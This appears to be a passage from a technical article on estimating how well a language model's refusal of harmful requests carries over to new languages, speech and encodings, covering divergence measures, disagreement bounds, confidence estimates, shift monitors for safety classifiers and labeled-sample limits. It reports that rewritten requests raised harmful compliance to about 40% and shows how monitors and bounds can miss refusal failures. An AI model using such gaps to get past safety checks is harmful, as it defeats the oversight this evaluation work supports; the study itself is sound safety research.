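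The safe teacher's behavior also transferred less well to new tasks in experiments. In one, a neural network learned to fly a simulated quadcopter to a target while avoiding high-risk regions or coping with disturbances. In another, the researchers fine-tuned a Llama 3.2 model on customer-management tasks, where it had to avoid some situations and deal with others that arose. Safety rules change how much reward is possible, so the researchers measured how far each student's actions were from its teacher's instead of comparing rewards. A student that acts differently from a safe teacher may be too cautious rather than dangerous.

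Part of the argument also applies to refusal. A model that never refuses makes the same decision for every request, so the Lipschitz constant L of its decision is 0. A model that refuses only harmful requests has to refuse "How do I forge my doctor's signature?" and answer "How do I read my doctor's signature?" If two such requests are a distance δ apart in the representation, L is at least 1/δ. Always refusing is just as simple as never refusing, since L is also 0, which may be why models sometimes make one error and sometimes the other on unfamiliar encodings.

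But the theory compares different tasks, and a new channel often carries the same task in another form. A model that maps Swahili and English requests to the same representation has no new decision to learn, however large L is. The result is therefore more relevant to an agent given an unfamiliar task in English than to a chat model given a familiar request in Swahili.

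## Estimating refusal failures on a new channel

A developer who plans to add speech or a new language wants to know the failure rate before people rely on the model. Unlabeled prompts from the new channel are usually easy to collect, so the estimates that take the least work use only those. The simplest approach is to measure the channel's divergence from English and assume that refusal gets worse as it grows.

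### Divergence and error in language tasks

Kashyap, Hazarika and colleagues (2020), in *Domain Divergences*, tested this assumption on three tasks: tagging parts of speech, finding names, and judging whether a review is positive. They fine-tuned DistilBERT, a small language model, on one collection of English text and tested it on another, in 130 combinations. They then correlated the drop in performance with 12 measures of the distance between the collections, including these four:

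| Measure | Parts of speech | Names | Reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy A-distance | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.54 |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence of word frequencies | 0.41 | 0.48 | 0.71 |
| Rényi divergence of word frequencies | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.72 |
| Cosine distance | 0.02 | 0.22 | −0.01 |

The proxy A-distance, which comes from a domain classifier, correlated moderately with the drop on every task. The highest correlation, 0.54, explains less than a third of the variation. Comparing word frequencies worked better on reviews, but it wouldn't help to rank new languages, because most languages in other scripts share so few words with English that the measure would be near its maximum for all of them. The correlations reported earlier for sentence retrieval across languages (0.73) and for the modality gap (0.71 and 0.78) are higher but come from far fewer cases.

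As expected, a divergence that accounts for the classifier in use predicted errors better on average than a general one, but only slightly. Sicilia and colleagues found that its rank correlation with the difference between source and target error was 0.58, compared with 0.54 for the general version. Using the classifier-specific version raised the correlation from −0.05 to 0.41 on Amazon reviews but lowered it from 0.41 to 0.14 on two collections of images.

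Performance can drop because the target is harder for any model, or because the model hasn't carried over what it learned. Calderon, Porat and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts*, separate these causes by also training a model on the target:

source drop = (source-trained model on source) − (source-trained model on target)

target drop = (target-trained model on target) − (source-trained model on target)

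The experiments on encoded text allow a rough version of this comparison for refusal. The Llama model that Li, Sovrano and colleagues adapted on harmless text complied with 1.7% of harmful requests in plain text and 40.3% in rewritten form, a source drop of 38.6 points. Adding rewritten refusals to its training reduced compliance with rewritten requests to 8.3%, a target drop of 32 points. Most of the gap between plain and rewritten requests was therefore a failure to transfer, and about 7 points of it remained after training on the target.

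Calderon and colleagues measured the source drop and the target drop for more than 14,000 shifts, using 21 models and seven tasks. In fine-tuned models, the correlation between word-frequency divergence and the target drop ranged from 0.02 for question answering to 0.73 for reviews. The correlation with the source drop, the one testers normally see, was below 0.1 on five of the seven tasks. In models that learned the task from examples in the prompt, no correlation exceeded 0.26.

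The correlations tended to be higher where the average drop was larger. Divergence might therefore predict failures better than these averages suggest for low-resource languages and encodings, where refusal can fail badly. But performance on the target followed the target-trained model's performance much more closely than it followed performance on the source. Calderon and colleagues conclude that a forecast needs some knowledge of the target, such as a labeled sample.

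Karouzos, Paraskevopoulos and Potamianos (2021), in *UDALM*, compared four ways of training a model, averaging results over 12 pairs of product categories, and saw no correlation between the proxy A-distance and accuracy on the target. Their own method, in which the model also learns to fill in missing words in target reviews, had the highest accuracy, at 91.7%, but it hardly reduced the distance compared with ordinary training, which reached 89.9%. Adversarial training brought the source and target closer together, but accuracy fell to 87.7%. Four averages can't rule out a correlation, but they are a reason not to choose between two models for the same channel by comparing their divergences.

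*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (Kumar, Smith and Yadav, May 2026) shows that refusal can transfer well despite a large divergence between training and test prompts. The researchers took versions of three models that lacked their usual safety training and trained them on pairs of safe and unsafe answers, using direct preference optimization. They then tested the models on three sets of harmful English prompts from other sources. A classifier separated the test prompts from the training prompts with an AUC of 0.964 to 0.998, compared with 0.503 for a random split of the training data.

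If the classifier's scores follow normal curves with equal spread, these AUCs correspond to error rates of about 10% and 2%. Half the proxy distance is then 80% to 96%, so the bound would be useless or nearly so. Safety training still greatly reduced the average share of harmful answers:

| Model | Before training | Ordinary training | Easy examples first |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B | 92% | 22% | 14% |
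| Qwen3-8B | 89% | 38% | 13% |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 74% | 10% | 3% |

Over-refusal stayed near zero on XSTest, so the models hadn't learned to refuse everything. The same AUCs apply to every row and column of the table, so the distance between the prompts can't explain why one model failed four times as often as another. Topic was more informative. After ordinary training, the models gave harmful answers to 29.7% of prompts on topics that were rare in the training data and 16.5% of prompts on other topics. The study used only English text, so it tests transfer to new wording and topics, not to a new channel.

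### Training a critic to disagree

Rosenfeld and Garg estimate the disagreement discrepancy, introduced earlier with the theory, by training a critic. Applied to refusal, their method would work like this:

1. The tester collects labeled English prompts and unlabeled target prompts, records whether the model refuses each one, and saves the activations.
2. The tester trains a linear critic on some of these prompts. The loss rewards the critic for making the same decision as the model on English prompts and the opposite decision on target prompts.
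3. The tester repeats the training with different settings and keeps the critic with the largest discrepancy on held-out prompts.
4. The held-out prompts also give the model's error in English, which completes the bound.

If m is how strongly the critic favors the model's decision, the loss is ln(1 + e^(−m)) for an English prompt and ln(1 + e^m) for a target prompt. With n_S and n_T held-out prompts from the source and target, the bound is:

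ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + (disagreement on target − disagreement on source) + √[(n_S + 4n_T) ln(1/δ) / (2 n_S n_T)]

For example, suppose the model is wrong on 2% of English prompts, and the critic disagrees with it on 5% of English prompts and 40% of target prompts. The first two terms add up to 37%. With 1,000 held-out prompts from each channel and δ = 0.05, the sampling term adds 8.7 points.

The bound assumes that the correct labeling's discrepancy is no larger than the critic's, and a tester can't confirm this without target labels. Rosenfeld and Garg point out that, apart from sampling error, this assumption is equivalent to the bound itself.

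*On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (Marchant, Cullen and colleagues, December 2025) corrected the loss used to train the critic. It proved that with three or more possible answers, a critic can perfectly minimize the original loss without having the largest discrepancy, so the bound may be too low. The new loss on target prompts is −ln(1 − q), where q is the probability the critic gives the model's answer. Critics trained with this loss had the larger discrepancy in almost 80% of 130 comparisons.

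The old and new losses are the same when there are only two possible answers, so the correction doesn't affect refusal as a yes-or-no decision. But a tester who sorts replies into refusals, useful answers and garbled text has three classes and should use the new loss. Marchant and colleagues also found that, with either loss, the bound failed more often than it should for small δ.

### Whether refusal meets the assumption

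Rosenfeld and Garg tested their method on images, and Marchant and colleagues used images and heart-disease records. Neither group tested it on refusal, but the threshold model suggests where it would work or fail.

In the earlier example of a downward slide, half the prompts are harmful and every score falls by 1.53. Suppose the critic can use any cutoff on the harmfulness score. The model refuses 47% of all prompts in English but only 20% on the new channel, so a critic that refuses everything disagrees with it on 53% of English prompts and 80% of target prompts. This gap of 27 percentage points is the largest that any cutoff produces. Without the sampling term, the bound is the 7% English error plus the gap, or 34%, and the actual error on the new channel is 30%. The original theorem gave a limit of about 60%.

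However, this result depends on the mix of prompts. If 75% of the target prompts are harmful, the actual error rises to 45%, but the bound falls to 24%. The additional harmful prompts keep the overall refusal rate up, which masks part of the decline. The assumption therefore fails, and a tester who has only unlabeled logs can't detect this.

The critic also can't find errors on target prompts that the model represents exactly like source prompts. Suppose a model represents some harmful Swahili requests exactly like harmless English ones. A critic that refuses the Swahili requests must also refuse the English ones, so it gains nothing. In the earlier four-point example, where harmful speech looks like harmless text and harmless speech looks like harmful text, the bound is 0% even though the error is 100%.

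Training that makes two channels look more alike may therefore make the bound less reliable. When Rosenfeld and Garg based the critic on the classifier's output scores, the bound held for 98.9% of shifts after ordinary training but only 75% after adversarial training.

Giving the critic more information can produce a large discrepancy even when the model makes no mistakes. In the example of sideways movement, speech changed the activations but not the harmfulness scores, and refusal worked perfectly. A critic limited to cutoffs on the score finds no discrepancy. But a linear critic that uses both activations could apply the rule "refuse if the first activation is above 4", which matches the model on all four English prompts but refuses none of the spoken ones. The discrepancy is then 50%.

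The same thing happens whenever one direction separates the channels cleanly and varies little within each. A linear critic can then match the model on English prompts while refusing every target prompt or answering every one. At least one of these two rules disagrees with the model on half or more of the target prompts. A critic that uses all the activations is therefore likely to give a limit of 50% or more for speech. Restricting the critic to one score can give a much lower limit that is wrong, though a tester who does this can at least use ablation to check whether refusal depends on that score.

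### Confidence-based estimates

A model's confidence in its own decisions provides another estimate that doesn't require target labels. For refusal, this could be the probability that the model gives to whichever decision it makes, refusing or answering. Rosenfeld and Garg compared their bound with four methods of this kind:

- Average confidence subtracts the model's mean confidence on the target from 100%. If the mean is 92%, the estimated error is 8%.
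- Difference of confidences starts from the source error and adds the fall in mean confidence between source and target.
- Average thresholded confidence chooses a cutoff so that the share of source inputs below it equals the source error. The estimate is the share of target inputs below the same cutoff.
- Confidence optimal transport measures how far the predicted probabilities on the target are from the mix of correct answers in the source.

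The comparison covered 11 collections of images. The table shows results for models without adversarial training:

| Method | Average distance from true error | Estimates that were not too low |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 10.6 points | 12% |
| Difference of confidences | 10.5 points | 17% |
| Average thresholded confidence | 6.7 points | 30% |
| Confidence optimal transport | 6.9 points | 26% |
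| Disagreement bound | 15.0 points | 99% |
| Disagreement bound without sampling term | 8.3 points | 76% |

The confidence methods' estimates were closer to the true error on average, but most were too low, and they tended to be further off when the true error was larger. This is a problem for safety testing because the estimates are most misleading on the channels where the model fails most.

The downward slide shows how this could happen with refusal. Suppose confidence is the distance between a prompt's score and the threshold. The model is wrong on about 7% of English prompts, and about 7% of English prompts score within 0.27 of the threshold. After the slide, 10% of prompts score that close, so the thresholded method estimates an error of 10%, when the actual error is 30%. Most of the harmful prompts that the model now answers score well below the threshold, so the model appears confident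 about them.

### Detecting shifts in safety classifiers

Instead of estimating an error rate, a monitor can simply raise an alarm when the inputs seem to have changed. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, tested this on four separate classifiers that score prompts for harm. The monitor keeps the most recent 100 or 200 scores and compares them with a fixed reference set, using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic:

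D = max over s of | (share of recent scores up to s) − (share of reference scores up to s) |

The monitor raises an alarm when D exceeds a limit set in advance on unshifted data. In 800 runs with five kinds of shift, it detected the shift 86.8% of the time without raising a false alarm on a matching unshifted stream. With the smaller window, detection took about 40 prompts on average.

The reference prompts were harmless and most of the shifted ones were harmful, so the monitor may have detected only the change in the share of harmful prompts. Leong states that the test measures whether a monitor detects a constructed change in scores, not whether it detects lost accuracy. In the threshold model, D is 0.42 if the share of harmful prompts falls from 50% to 1%, even though the model handles each kind of prompt as well as before. D is only 0.28 for the downward slide, after which the model fails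 to refuse 60% of harmful prompts. If the link between recognizing harm and refusing breaks, the harmfulness scores don't change, so D is 0.

False alarms were 5.4 times as common on ordinary traffic from varied sources, unless Leong recalibrated the monitor on similar traffic.

After an alarm, Leong's system is meant to adapt by giving more weight to reference prompts that resemble the new ones. This failed for three of the four classifiers, with no visible warning. The method estimates the weights with a classifier that distinguishes old prompts from new ones. Because this classifier separated them perfectly, every weight fell to its minimum. This is an example of the problem described earlier, where weighting can't help because the source and target don't overlap.

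The system outputs a set of possible labels for each prompt. Under a shift over time, compressing the prompt representations to 32 dimensions raised the share of sets containing the correct label by 33 percentage points for Llama Guard and 20.5 for ShieldGemma. Leong did not repeat the measurement for the other kinds of shift.

### How much a labeled sample shows

A tester can avoid most of these assumptions by running the model on labeled prompts from the new channel. Suppose the model refuses all of 100 independent harmful prompts. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^100, which equals 5% when p is 2.95%. The 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is therefore about 3%.

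| Harmful prompts | Failures | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 0 | 3.0% |
| 100 | 1 | 4.7% |
| 100 | 5 | 10.2% |
| 300 | 0 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0 | 0.1% |

When there are no failures, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of prompts, or about 3% for 100 prompts. Another 100 harmless prompts give a similar limit on over-refusal. By comparison, the sampling term in the disagreement bound falls to 3% only with more than 8,000 held-out prompts from each channel, and the bound still relies on an assumption about the correct answers. The labeled sample can also help improve a refusal threshold, and a few labels can be enough to do this in a low-resource language.

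The 3% limit applies only to prompts like those in the sample. If the tester translated English prompts, the limit doesn't cover requests that mention local groups or places. If the prompts were blunt, it doesn't cover disguised ones. It also doesn't apply when someone deliberately searches for a prompt that avoids refusal, because that search samples from a different distribution.

The prompts also have to be independent. Suppose the 100 prompts are 20 requests, each worded in five ways, and the model treats every wording of a request alike. Then the effective sample size is 20, and the upper limit is 14%.

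Errors in judging the replies can matter even more. The safety classifier that Balaji and colleagues checked missed 74% of unsafe replies. If a judge with that miss rate reported no failures in 100 replies, the upper limit on the true failure rate would be about 11% instead of 3%. Leong found that OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, when used as judges with a 16-token limit, returned no valid scores in 100 attempts because their hidden reasoning used up the limit. Software that assigns a default score when the judge's output is empty could record all of these prompts as safe.

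### From tested channels to an untested one

Testing any number of Swahili prompts gives no statistical limit on failures in Igala or speech. *Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, October 2026) presents a framework for calculating how many channels a tester would need to test. The framework is called Aligned-PAC, after "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning, the standard theory of how many examples a learner needs.

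Aligned-PAC samples at two levels, first requirements and then examples of each. A requirement consists of a loss function, a distribution of examples and the highest acceptable average loss. The goal is a model that is unlikely to violate a randomly drawn requirement. In Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's example, a self-driving car has to meet one requirement for ordinary driving and another for rare hazards. For refusal, each channel could be a requirement, with a limit such as 5% harmful compliance.

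Suppose a tester draws five channels at random and the model stays within the limit in all of them. The calculation used for prompts, applied to channels, gives an upper bound of 1 − 0.05^(1/5) = 45% on the share of channels in which the model violates the limit. Lowering that bound to 5% would take 59 channels without a violation. Testing more prompts in each channel makes the five verdicts more reliable but doesn't lower the bound.

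In practice, a tester has to estimate whether the model meets each requirement from a limited number of examples. The first theorem in the paper covers this case. It measures violations by how far the average loss exceeds its limit, squared, and compares new requirements with those used in training. To estimate the difference to within ε, with probability 1 − δ, it is enough to test this many new requirements:

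N = 8 ln(4/δ) / ε²

Each requirement needs only 1/ε examples. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the test needs 3,506 requirements with 10 examples each, plus a similar number of fresh examples from the training requirements. The guarantee holds for any model and training method, as long as the model doesn't change during the test. The figure of 3,506 is a worst case, so fewer requirements may be enough in practice.

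The calculation also assumes that the tester draws the requirements at random. Testers usually choose channels that have many users or plenty of data, where refusal probably works best. Languages, at least, could be sampled at random. If the 60 languages studied by Neuwinger and colleagues had been a random sample of the languages people use with a model, and the model had met the limit in all 60, at most about 5% of those languages would violate it. This result wouldn't extend to images or speech. For encodings, there is no complete list to sample from.

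Any claim about an untested channel needs an assumption about how that channel relates to the tested ones. For example, a tester who has results for English but not Igala might assume that the model represents harmful requests the same way in both languages, and that refusal depends on the same direction in activation space. A tester with access to the activations can check this, but only by running some Igala prompts.
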